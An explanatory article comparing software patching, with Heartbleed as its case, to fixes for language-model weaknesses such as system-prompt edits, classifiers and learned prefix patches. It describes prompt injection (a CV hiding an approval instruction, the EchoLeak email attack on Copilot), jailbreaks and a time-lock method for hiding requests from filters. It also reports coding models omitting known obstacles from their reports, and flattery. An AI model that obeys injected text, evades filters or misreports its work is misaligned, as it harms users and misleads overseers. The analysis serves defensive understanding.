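# What patching means for a weakness in an AI model, compared with a software bug

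## What is a software patch, and what is a weakness in a model?

A patch is a change that removes or blocks a known fault in a deployed system. Souppaya and Scarfone (2022), in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, describe patching as preventive maintenance and "a cost of doing business". Companies that release language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, find faults in their products too. For example, a user may discover a phrasing that gets past the model's refusals, or the model may turn out to flatter people whatever they write. The industry also calls its response to such a fault a "patch". But no line of code in a language model contains the fault, so the developer has to change the instructions the model receives, the filters around it, or the model itself.

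How well the software term "patch" applies to AI models depends on what repair involves in each case. Software repair is much easier to describe.

### One bug, from report to repair

Servers across the web use OpenSSL, a free code library, to encrypt their connections. Its heartbeat feature lets a computer check that the machine at the other end is still there. The computer sends a short message and a number stating the message's length, and the other machine sends the message back. Starting in March 2012, OpenSSL's code did not check the stated length against the message's actual length. A request could contain a few bytes and state a length of 64,000, and the reply would contain those few bytes followed by whatever was next to them in the server's memory, possibly including passwords and private keys. This bug became known as Heartbleed. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimated in *The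 Matter of Heartbleed* that 24% to 55% of the encrypted sites among the web's million most popular were initially vulnerable.

Neel Mehta, who worked on security at Google, found the fault on March 21, 2014, and Google repaired its own servers the same day. Google told the OpenSSL team on April 1. A security firm independently found the same fault a day later, which sped up the release, and the team published a repaired version, 1.0.1g, on April 7. In its advisory, OpenSSL (2014) listed the affected versions and told users to upgrade. For users who could not, it offered a form of containment, a quick measure that limits harm while the underlying weakness remains. They could rebuild the program without the heartbeat.

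The advisory also carried an identifier, CVE-2014-0160. A CVE identifier is a public label for one vulnerability that lets everyone refer to the same fault. A software supplier or another authorised body assigns it under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024). The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10 based on its characteristics. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics*, this score is "not a measure of risk". The score can also vary considerably with the version of the formula. *CVE-2014-0160* (2014), an entry by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives Heartbleed 7.5 (high) under version 3 and 5.0 (medium) under version 2.

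The repair, *Add heartbeat extension bounds check* by the developer Stephen Henson, added 27 lines of code and deleted 13 across two source files. The important change is one comparison. Let n be the stated length of the message and L the size of the request that arrived. A proper request needs one byte for its type, two for the length field, n for the message and at least 16 for padding. The program now drops the request without answering if 1 + 2 + n + 16 > L. NIST's *BF Specification of CVE-2014-0160 Heartbleed* traces the missing check to one numbered line in each of the two files.

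Five days after the release, the programmer Mike Bland (2014) supplied a regression test in *heartbeat_test.c*. A regression is the return of a fault that an earlier version had fixed, or the loss of a behaviour it had right. Developers can catch regressions by rerunning such a test on every later version. Bland's test sends a 26-character request with a stated length of 1,024. A repaired version sends nothing back, but a faulty one returns 1,024 characters and fails the test. Four of the nine tests in the file send requests with the correct length and check that they still get the proper answer, since a repair that broke the heartbeat would also be a regression.

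A patch protects a server only once its owner installs the new version. Durumeric and colleagues found that all but five of the hundred most popular sites were safe within 24 hours, but patching levelled off after about two weeks, and 3% of the encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable after almost two months. When the researchers wrote to the operators of the remaining vulnerable machines, patching among those they contacted rose by 47%. The new version also did not secure keys that had already leaked. Of the sites that were still vulnerable after two days, only a tenth replaced their security certificates within the next month, and 14% of those kept the old private key, which made the replacement pointless.

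This last step is shorter when the developer hosts the software. In December 2025 the database company MongoDB discovered a fault of the same kind, which the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-14847* entry classes as mishandled length information. MongoDB (2025) spent about two days developing and testing a fix. By the sixth day it had patched all the databases it hosts for customers, and it published the CVE record the next day. Customers who ran their own copies still had to install the new version themselves. Most people use language models hosted on the developer's servers, where a change reaches all users without any effort on their part.

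### How a language model comes about

A language model learns its behaviour from data rather than relying on hand-written instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) draws this contrast between deep learning, the method behind these models, and software engineering. The model is a network of simple calculating units in layers, and every connection between units has a strength, called its weight. Large models have many billions of weights. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and a fairly ordinary program to run them has the model.

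In pretraining, the model predicts what comes next in passages from a huge collection of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the errors. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly, including text its developer would not want it to continue. The developer then trains the model on desired behaviour, either by giving it examples of helpful answers and refusals or by rewarding answers that score well, and the algorithm adjusts the same weights again. Developers save versions of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. A new release of a model is a new checkpoint.

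Developers can rarely start over to fix one fault because, according to Bengio and colleagues, developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. They also note that a developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them for anyone to download, so the old version stays in circulation.

Customers normally use a checkpoint inside a product. The developer places a system prompt, its standing instructions to the model, before the user's text. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, publishes its system prompts. Most large developers also add safety classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller models that screen inputs or outputs and can block them. A classifier has its own weights and training data, so a developer can replace it without changing the main model. When Anthropic wanted its biology classifier to let through more harmless requests, it rewrote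 the rules that separate permitted from forbidden content, used them to make new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught the dangerous material.

Two products built on the same weights can behave very differently. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one model that the company released under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 went with fewer safeguards to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. If a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, another, less capable model answers it. So people may say "the model refused" when the classifier made the decision, and a developer who wants to change what the product refuses can change either the model or the classifier.

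### What counts as a weakness

A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and a forbidden answer on the next. To allow for this, let p(x) be the probability that the system responds to the input x in a way its developer meant to prevent. A model weakness is then a set of inputs for which p(x) is higher than the developer will accept. For Heartbleed, the corresponding set was exactly the requests with 19 + n > L. Nobody has a formula for the set of prompts that make a language model misbehave, and p(x) might be 0.9 for one prompt in the set and 0.01 for another.

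Testers estimate p by measuring the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour. A rate of 2% could mean that every prompt in the test works once in fifty tries, or that two prompts in a hundred work every time. The second case is far better for an attacker, who can use those two prompts and discard the rest. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability 0.01, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

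Behaviour that a developer meant to prevent can arise in different ways. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, used by someone who wants the forbidden output. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in a web page, an email or a document that the model reads while working, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. Other weaknesses don't require an attacker. A model with a disposition to flatter will praise a bad business plan even when an honest user wants a candid opinion. The inputs that trigger this flattery are everyday requests, so a developer can't block them without blocking ordinary use of the product.

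Ordinary bugs in the software around a model are different from weaknesses in the model itself. If a mistake in the code of a chatbot's website shows one customer another customer's conversations, an engineer can find and correct it, as engineers did with Heartbleed. In an analysis older than today's chatbots, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, listed both attacks that alter inputs to make a properly working machine-learning system err and attacks that use bugs in the surrounding software to gain access to the computers running it. CSET warned that patches for machine-learning vulnerabilities often fix the problem only partly, and require significant spending or significantly reduce performance.

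Security organisations have nonetheless tried to document jailbreaks the way they document software bugs. The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) is a vulnerability note, a format that normally lists the broken versions and the repaired one. It describes two techniques, one of which worked on eight companies' services with almost identical wording. Its "Solution" section has a single sentence stating that vendors have altered their services, with no version number to upgrade to. The Chinese developer DeepSeek replied that this was "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not a vulnerability in the system's architecture. The note includes DeepSeek in its list of affected services but marks it "Not Affected" further down.

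The CVE Program's rules do not exclude AI, since a numbering authority may not decide based on the type of technology alone. But their method of counting vulnerabilities is suited to code. Vulnerabilities count as separate if they can be fixed independently, and several products share one identifier only if they share the vulnerable code. Eight models that are vulnerable to the same wording share no such code, as far as anyone outside the companies knows. Under a literal reading of the rules, they would probably count as eight vulnerabilities, which obscures the striking finding that the same wording worked on all of them.

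### Four routes and three sizes of fix

A developer who wants to do something about a model weakness can intervene in four places.

- A new system prompt changes the text that the model reads before the user's message, and leaves the weights alone.
- A new or retrained safety classifier changes the screening of what goes into the model and what comes out.
- Refusal fine-tuning, which is further training on examples in which the model declines harmful requests, changes the weights of the existing model.
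- Retraining or editing also changes the weights, either by repeating earlier stages of training with different data or by altering the particular weights that seem to carry a piece of knowledge or a behaviour.

Fixes also differ in how many inputs they cover. The narrowest fix blocks only one prompt, like a software filter that drops heartbeat requests only if they state a length of exactly 1,024. A request stating 1,025 would still get through.

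A broader kind of patch blocks a technique, whatever words an attacker uses. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also caused more false positives (harmless requests that a safeguard blocks or a model refuses) in routine coding and debugging. It did not change the model's ability to find vulnerabilities, which Anthropic had no reason to remove, since the partners who use Mythos 5 rely on the same model for that work.

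The breadth of a jailbreak does not determine the size of its fix. Many jailbreaks unblock only one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak is one technique that unblocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that thousands of hours of testing had not turned up a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Blocking one would still fix only that technique, and a different technique might unblock the same range again. Breadth does count towards severity. Anthropic has drafted a counterpart to CVSS that runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and a jailbreak scores higher on it the more kinds of attack it works for. Raters may also raise the score if the jailbreak exploits something fundamental that "will take a long time to patch".

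The largest fix removes the behaviour, so that p(x) is acceptably low for every input, including those nobody has thought of yet. Heartbleed's patch did this with one comparison that it applies to every stated length, so a test with a length of 1,024 is also evidence about 1,025. A language model has no such comparison to check, and Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks.

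## Which properties of a software patch does a model fix have?

OpenSSL's engineers could locate the Heartbleed fault and test their repair. The repair blocked every heartbeat request with a false length, left valid requests alone and came with a version number that server owners could check. A fix to a language model has only some of these properties, and the same is true of many software patches.

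### Finding the fault and checking the fix

A model's developer has no faulty line of code to correct. Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, CSET's analysis of machine-learning vulnerabilities, listed four ways in which these vulnerabilities tend to differ from ordinary ones:

- Patches are harder to make, and often partial or costly.
- Many systems stay vulnerable because the vendor knows about the weakness but cannot fix it or decides not to.
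- A vulnerability may exist in only one user's copy, because some systems adapt to the person using them.
- Demonstration attacks are less useful to real attackers, because they are brittle and often fail outside the laboratory.

Lohn and Hoffman wrote this in March 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and much of their evidence concerned image classifiers. In a competition to make classifiers resist subtly altered pictures, the winning entry's accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, and the alterations still worked more than half of the time. They also mention that OpenAI left a bug in GPT-3 unfixed because retraining would have cost an estimated $4.6 million. Cost is an even stronger reason not to retrain today. However, the point about brittle demonstrations is much weaker now, because a jailbreak needs no special lighting or camera angle and anyone with an account can type it in. One of the two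 techniques in the CERT Coordination Center's note worked on eight companies' services.

Software developers can check a security patch by running the original attack again. *x.js* (Afonso, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) automated this for JavaScript packages by running a working exploit against the patched version and marking the patch valid if the exploit no longer had its effect. Two packages were still exploitable in their latest releases, although the advisories listed them as patched. A valid mark covers only the exploit that the researchers ran, and a variant might still work. Ordinary tests establish even less, since a program can pass them all and remain exploitable. *VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of PyYAML, a Python library whose incomplete fix for one vulnerability later let attackers run code.

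A model developer can rerun the attack too, but a single refusal is weak evidence of a fix when the model picks its words partly at random. If a prompt works with probability p, the model refuses it k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. A prompt that works 3% of the time therefore has about a 5% chance of being refused 100 times in a row. To rule out a success rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 3,000 refusals in a row, and those are evidence about only one prompt. The developer also has to try other prompts and hope that they resemble what attackers will write.

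Side effects are hard to check for the same reason. Bland's tests for Heartbleed could cover the heartbeat's proper behaviour with four correct requests, but tests for a chatbot would have to cover nearly everything people ask of it. Lohn and Hoffman add that a defence against one attack can increase exposure to another. For example, a defence that stops attackers from hiding a tank from an image classifier may make it easier for them to cause false detections of tanks.

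### Instructions and data

The best software repairs prevent a whole class of attacks. One such class is SQL injection, named after SQL, the language programs use to query databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text straight into a query, a visitor can type SQL instead of a name and make the database run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with placeholders and supplies the visitor's text separately, as the values to fill them. The database never interprets those values as commands, whatever they contain.

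In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, David C argues that it is dangerous to treat the two as the same problem, as many security professionals do. In his example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it. The model may comply. There is no equivalent of a parameterised query to stop this, because a language model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can mark the CV as data, train the model to give it less authority or scan it for suspicious phrases. In David C's view, all of these try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one, so there is a good chance that nobody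 will ever mitigate prompt injection as properly as parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection.

This argument rests on how current models work and is not a proof, and a different design might keep instructions and data apart. For now, David C recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security jargon, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without its privileges can trick into using them on their behalf. If the model can't be made reliable, ordinary code can still restrict what it can do. An assistant reading a stranger's email, for instance, should have no more access to tools than the stranger would. He also warns against blocking known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways.

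EchoLeak, a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Security reported in 2025, involved both the model and the software around it. Copilot answers questions using the user's emails and files. An attacker could send the user an email containing instructions for the model, and if Copilot later drew on that email to answer a question, it could send private data to the attacker without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft gave the fault the identifier CVE-2025-32711 and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

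The model followed instructions in an email, which was a weakness in the model. The data leaked through ordinary software. The program that displayed Copilot's answer could load an outside address that the model had written into the answer, and the rules about permitted addresses had a gap. Engineers can close a gap like that by changing specific code. Data can then no longer leak by that route, even if the model still follows the email's instructions, but another product with a different route would need its own repair.

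### A small chance, many attempts

A weakness that can still be exploited at a low success rate may be useful to an attacker who can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At 1% per attempt, 100 attempts give about a 63% chance of success.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 100 attempts | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 95% chance |
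|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 63% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 693 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 6,932 | 29,956 |

If a fix cuts an attack's success rate to a tenth, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. This helps a lot if every attempt costs money or risks detection, but much less if a script can make thousands of attempts overnight. By contrast, a server patched against Heartbleed drops the attacker's request every time, so repeating the attack doesn't help.

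But attempts are often not independent. Suppose that 1% of an attacker's prompts always work and the others never do. The average success rate is still 1%, but an attacker who picks one prompt at random and sends it 100 times has only a 1% chance of success. An attacker who draws a new prompt each time still has a 63% chance. Repeating a prompt is also nearly useless if the model always gives its most likely answer, because it will usually refuse again.

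Attempts are also not independent if the attacker learns from them. An attacker who studies each refusal and adjusts the next prompt should do better than 63%. Defenders can also use failed attempts to detect an attack. If a developer closes an account after ten failures, an attacker with a 1% success rate has only about a 10% chance of succeeding before the account is closed, though they could open another account and continue. David C recommends logging enough to notice failed tool calls, since attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works.

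### Proofs that filters have holes

Retrying only helps if some prompt works in the first place. Two mathematical arguments bear on whether a developer could ever block them all.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which, roughly, any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. In June 2026 NIST, where Vassilev is a scientist, presented the result as a proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt.

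1. Take the set of all prompts that a policy forbids. It is infinite, because adding harmless text to a forbidden prompt gives a longer forbidden prompt.
2. Choose a number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n". There are only finitely many programs of length n or less, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts x.
3. Suppose that a checker could verify a proof of the statement for one of these prompts. Then someone could write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, stops at the first proof the checker accepts, and outputs that prompt.
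4. This program has to contain the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, and a fixed amount of other code. For a large n, the program is much shorter than n. But it outputs x, and every program that outputs x was supposed to be longer than n.

So for large n the checker can never verify the statement, even when it is true. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin used this reasoning in the 1970s, and it is sound. But the unprovable statement is about the length of programs that print a prompt, and a filter can recognise a request for a bomb recipe without knowing the shortest program that prints it. The search in the third step even runs through the forbidden prompts, which assumes there is some way to list them. A simpler problem is that the proof doesn't use the requirement that harmless prompts get an answer, although Vassilev's definition of alignment includes it. Any theorem against robust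 filters needs this requirement, because a filter that blocks everything lets no attack through.

Real models limit prompt length, which makes the set of possible prompts finite, and Vassilev offers a second version of the theorem for them. The accompanying practical observation is more persuasive. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible prompts of just 20 tokens, so no company can test them all. NIST's advice follows from this observation and does not depend on Gödel's theorem. It advises developers to keep searching for new attacks, keep updating their guardrails and prepare to recover quickly when an attack succeeds, with the aim of making new attacks cost more than attackers can afford.

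*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) addresses more directly whether filters can work. It considers a filter that reads prompts before the model does and runs significantly faster than the model, which is the usual arrangement. *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) explains that developers like filters because they are cheap and easy to add after a release, but that this means the filter has less computing power than the model behind it.

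The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic device that lets anyone lock a message quickly but requires a set amount of computation to open it, with no shortcut. An attacker could lock a forbidden request in such a puzzle and place it inside a prompt that otherwise looks innocent. A model that runs long enough could open the puzzle and follow the request, but a much faster filter could not open it in time or distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

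The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which is a standard but unproved assumption in cryptography. It also requires a wide variety of innocent prompts for the attack to hide among, and a filter that runs without full access to the model's weights. Even then, it proves only that there are models for which every such filter fails. Ball and colleagues construct one and concede that its behaviour may be contrived, so the theorem doesn't establish that any commercial model has this flaw. Still, Quanta Magazine reports that other researchers used the same gap in computing power, by simpler means, to get past the filters of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

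The result does not rule out filters with access to the model's internal workings, or filters about as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that a developer who used a filter that powerful would then have to align it too. They also prove that filters on the model's answers can fail, even if they are slower than the model, but only where the harm is hard to recognise. Where it is easy to recognise, they note, an output filter is trivial to build. Developers can still block known techniques, but the result undercuts any claim that a small, fast filter on prompts is a complete defence.

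### How often software patches fail

Heartbleed's repair was unusually clean, so it makes software patching look more reliable than it usually is. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) found that at least 14.8% to 24.4% of sampled fixes for bugs of all kinds in large operating systems were wrong and had affected users. A later survey of 682 open-source projects, summarised in *Security Fix Dynamics* (Beale, 2026), estimated that about 7% of security fixes were incomplete and 5% broke something else.

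Qi, Li and Wang (2026), in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, got a lower figure from a larger set. Of 25,113 vulnerabilities with open-source patches, 1,646 had more than one patch on record. Often the extra patches applied the same repair to another version of the software, but 641 vulnerabilities (about 2.6% of the 25,113) had an incomplete first fix, and 119 had a fix that introduced a bug. The 2.6% is probably too low, because vulnerability databases tend not to list later corrections.

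One example, CVE-2012-0038, is a fault in Linux's XFS file system that closely resembles Heartbleed. The first patch compared a count with a permitted maximum, but the program stored the count as a number that could be negative, so a huge count could turn negative and pass the check. The developers needed 18 more days to produce a correct patch.

The measured failure rate also depends on how hard people look. Beale, who had Claude models do most of the analysis, counted how often fixes to the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, were themselves later fixed. Fixes made from 2018 to 2023 received an average of about 0.08 further fixes each within two years. Smaller fixes received fewer, with an average for 2014 to 2024 of 0.02 for changes of one or two lines and 0.35 for changes of 81 to 160 lines. In 2026, the rate at which developers found faults in code more than six months old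 roughly tripled, for both earlier fixes and ordinary code. The rate rose because people were finding more of the existing faults, very likely with the help of AI, not because the old code had got worse.

Some failed patches go unnoticed for years. *P2Patch* (2026) identified attacks that still worked after the official fix. Developers eventually closed some of these gaps, after a median of just over two years and, in one case, nine and a half years, but nine gaps are still open.

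Attackers exploit the flaws that incomplete patches leave behind. Stone (2022), a researcher in Google's Project Zero team, examined the 18 zero-days (vulnerabilities that attackers exploited before the vendor had a fix) found in the first half of 2022. At least nine were variants of vulnerabilities that vendors had already patched. Over the whole year the share was somewhat lower, at over 40% of 41 zero-days, according to a news report, The Record's *Google*. These figures cover only vulnerabilities that attackers chose to exploit, so they don't mean that half of all patches fail. But in several cases the vendor had blocked the path that the known attack took and left the underlying fault in place, much like a model developer who blocks one wording of a jailbreak.

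Later changes to the code can undo even a complete fix. In another post, Stone (2022) traced a fault in Apple's Safari browser. Developers had fixed it in 2013 on every path they could find and added a test. In 2016, a large reorganisation of the code reversed part of the fix. The test didn't catch this because it reached the fault by a different path. The fault remained until January 2022, by which time attackers were using it.

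So software patches often miss variants, and the contrast with models is weaker than the Heartbleed case suggests. Developers still have very different options for dealing with a missed variant in software than in a model. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines 26 incomplete fixes in the Linux kernel. A common cause was that the developer understood the fault but overlooked similar code elsewhere. One patch corrected several file systems but missed another with the same problem. Liu and colleagues then searched for code resembling faults that developers had already fixed, and found two previously unknown incomplete fixes.

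A model developer can't search the weights for other places with the same mistake. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, a position paper from 2024, compared the jailbreak fixes of the time to "bandaids" that target one attack mechanism and may leave many similar ones open. The developer has to find the similar ones by writing new attacks and trying them.

### Delivery and version numbers

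Fixes are easier to distribute for a hosted model than for most software. Beer (2022), also of Project Zero, described vulnerabilities in the Mali graphics processor that its maker had already fixed. The fixes had not yet reached phones that used the processor, including models from Samsung, Xiaomi and Google, so they remained vulnerable. The operator of a hosted chatbot doesn't have to wait for a chain of manufacturers to pass on a fix. This advantage disappears once people have downloaded a model's weights.

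Users of ordinary software can usually tell which version they have. The vendor gives everyone the same patch and often publishes its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Lohn and Hoffman worried that this would stop working once every user had a slightly different model. A hash still identifies the exact file for downloaded weights, but customers of a hosted product have no file to hash. Some developers offer dated checkpoints, but the date applies only to the weights, and the developer can replace the classifier used with them without changing the model's name.

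Lohn and Hoffman wanted researchers to publish more working demonstrations of attacks, since a security team might have no other way to learn whether its system was vulnerable. They considered this fairly safe because attacks in 2022 were so unreliable. A demonstration against a chatbot, however, may be a prompt that anyone can copy.

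## What can a change to the system prompt fix?

Editing the system prompt is the quickest way to fix a hosted model and requires no training. It works best for faults that users aren't trying to cause, such as a wrong tone or an incomplete report, and worst against users who want the forbidden output.

### How a few sentences change the output

A developer can change how likely a model is to give a particular answer by editing the system prompt, without changing the model's weights. For example, adding a request for short answers makes them more likely, because the model's training included many cases in which the answer followed a similar instruction. The change takes effect as soon as the developer's servers start sending the new prompt, which can be within minutes. The developer should still test it first, since one sentence can affect every conversation.

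OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* includes an example of such text. For a coding benchmark, OpenAI instructed the model to avoid unnecessary test files, reuse existing utilities and follow the project's conventions. These instructions were similar to part of those in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

Nothing forces the model to follow a system prompt, because the prompt is text in the same sequence as everything else the model reads. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority, but a long conversation, a pasted document or an insistent user also affects what the model is likely to write.

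A system prompt also belongs to a product, not to the model. Companies that build on a model through its API, the interface that lets other programs send it requests, usually write their own system prompts. OpenAI notes that its benchmark results may differ slightly from what ChatGPT produces, partly because the system prompts differ. A sentence added to ChatGPT's prompt therefore has no effect on another company's app that uses the same model. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can leave out the developer's prompt.

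### When the prompt is the fault

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on his social network, X. Early on May 14, 2025, someone changed its system prompt. Grok then made false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions for several hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said the unauthorised change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic".

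This is about as close as a chatbot gets to an ordinary software bug. The fault was in text that people could find, and deleting it removed the cause. One person can fix such a text in minutes, but can also break it just as quickly. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that the person responsible had got around the existing review, so xAI promised additional checks on prompt edits and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing the prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

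It can be hard to tell which behaviour a prompt change caused. Grok also questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether this was related to the May 14 change.

Publishing the prompts did not prevent the next incident. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic messages, days after xAI had added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted that instruction and later blamed a code update that had restored outdated instructions for 16 hours, including one to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. The instruction about tone looks harmless, but following it means answering a hateful post with a hateful reply. Reviewers would have had to test the prompt on hateful posts to discover this.

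### When the fault is in the model

OpenAI's Codex instructions are a better test of the method because they compensate for a fault in the model itself. When a coding agent finishes a task, it reports on what it did, and the user needs to know about obstacles such as a missing file. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they knew about (Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists this under the heading "Blocker Deception". OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions, according to its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

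A change to the system prompt is well suited to an omission like this because the model is already able to mention a missing file, the user wants to hear about it, and nobody in the conversation is working against the instruction. But the change leaves the weights as they were, so the tendency is likely to reappear wherever the models run without those instructions. The two models had also lost some resistance to jailbreaks. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse, and he considers that problem only partly mitigated.

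A developer can also use a new prompt to contain a weakness while preparing a more thorough fix. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it edited ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce flattery shortly before withdrawing the GPT-4o update that had caused it.

### Training a prefix

A developer who writes a system prompt has to guess which words will work. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) instead uses an algorithm to search for a patch. A model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, before doing anything else with it. The patch, P, is 50 such vectors placed in front of the user's text, and training can set their numbers to any values, including ones that correspond to no word. For Llama-2-7B, a model that Meta released in 2023, each vector has 4,096 numbers, so the whole patch has about 200,000, or 0.003% of the number of weights in the model.

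The aim is to make a flawed model behave like a safer reference model. Ideally, P would minimise the average over many prompts x of

KL( p_ref(· | x) ‖ p(· | P, x) ),

where p_ref gives the reference model's probabilities for the next token and p gives the flawed model's. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero if they are identical. Calculating it requires the reference model's probabilities, which a company often can't get if it only has access to the model's answers. The researchers therefore approximated it in two stages:

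1. The reference model answers each training prompt, always choosing its most likely next token. Call the answer y*.
2. An algorithm adjusts P to make the flawed model more likely to write y*, by minimising −Σ log p(y*ₜ | P, x, y*₍before t₎) over all the tokens of all the answers. The model's own weights stay fixed.
3. Each prompt now gets a pair of answers, a preferred one (w) from the reference model and a rejected one (l) from the unpatched model. The researchers discard pairs in which the two are about equally safe or the preferred one isn't safe enough. For toxicity, the scores had to differ by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the preferred answer could score at most 0.5.
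4. The algorithm adjusts P again to minimise −log σ(βr). Here r = log[p(w | P, x) / p(w | x)] − log[p(l | P, x) / p(l | x)], σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β was 0.1. The value of r goes up when the patch makes the preferred answer more likely or the rejected one less likely.

Both stages were necessary. With the first stage alone, the model wrote fluently but was nearly as toxic as before. The second stage alone reduced toxicity but made the text much worse. When patches started from the vectors of a written safety instruction, 82% of prompts produced no toxic answer, compared with 34% when they started from random numbers. So the learned patch is partly an improved version of an ordinary system prompt.

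### What the learned patches achieved

Arif and colleagues trained patches for three faults. For toxicity, they gave models text openings that tend to lead to abuse, sampled 25 continuations of each, and counted the openings that produced at least one toxic continuation. For gender bias, they counted sentences with gendered words in continuations of prompts about people. For compliance with harmful requests, they first trained models further to make them overly compliant, then counted how many of 320 requests got an unsafe answer. They compared each patch with a one-line instruction, such as "Generate safe responses."

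| Fault and model | No patch | Written instruction | Learned patch | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic openings, Llama-2-7B | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
| Toxic openings, Llama-3-8B | 98.3% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
| Toxic openings, Aya-23-8B | 96.7% | 90.3% | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Gendered sentences, Llama-2-7B | 29% | 28% | 1% | 0% |
| Gendered sentences, Vicuna-7B | 31% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
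| Gendered sentences, Vicuna-13B | 33% | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsafe answers, Gemma2-9B | 68.0% | 40.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsafe answers, Mistral-7B | 70.0% | 57.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsafe answers, Llama-3-8B | 68.0% | 28.1% | 0% | 0% |

The written instruction did poorly, but the comparison is somewhat unfair. In the toxicity tests, the unpatched models had no safety training, and Llama-2 and Llama-3 were pretrained models that had not been trained to follow instructions. All the models are also small and old. A 2026 chatbot would follow a written instruction much more reliably.

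The gender results look better than they are. The score counts gendered words, so a model can get a perfect score by writing generic text. Vicuna-7B seems to have done this. The patched model described almost the same sociable person, eager to learn new things, when asked to continue a sentence about a friend who likes grey and another about a friend who likes collecting. The researchers also measured how unevenly the models divided their probabilities between male and female words. The patch lowered Vicuna-13B's score on this measure only from 0.45 to 0.43, compared with 0.14 for the reference model. The patch stopped the model from writing "he" and "she" but left most of the underlying preference in place.

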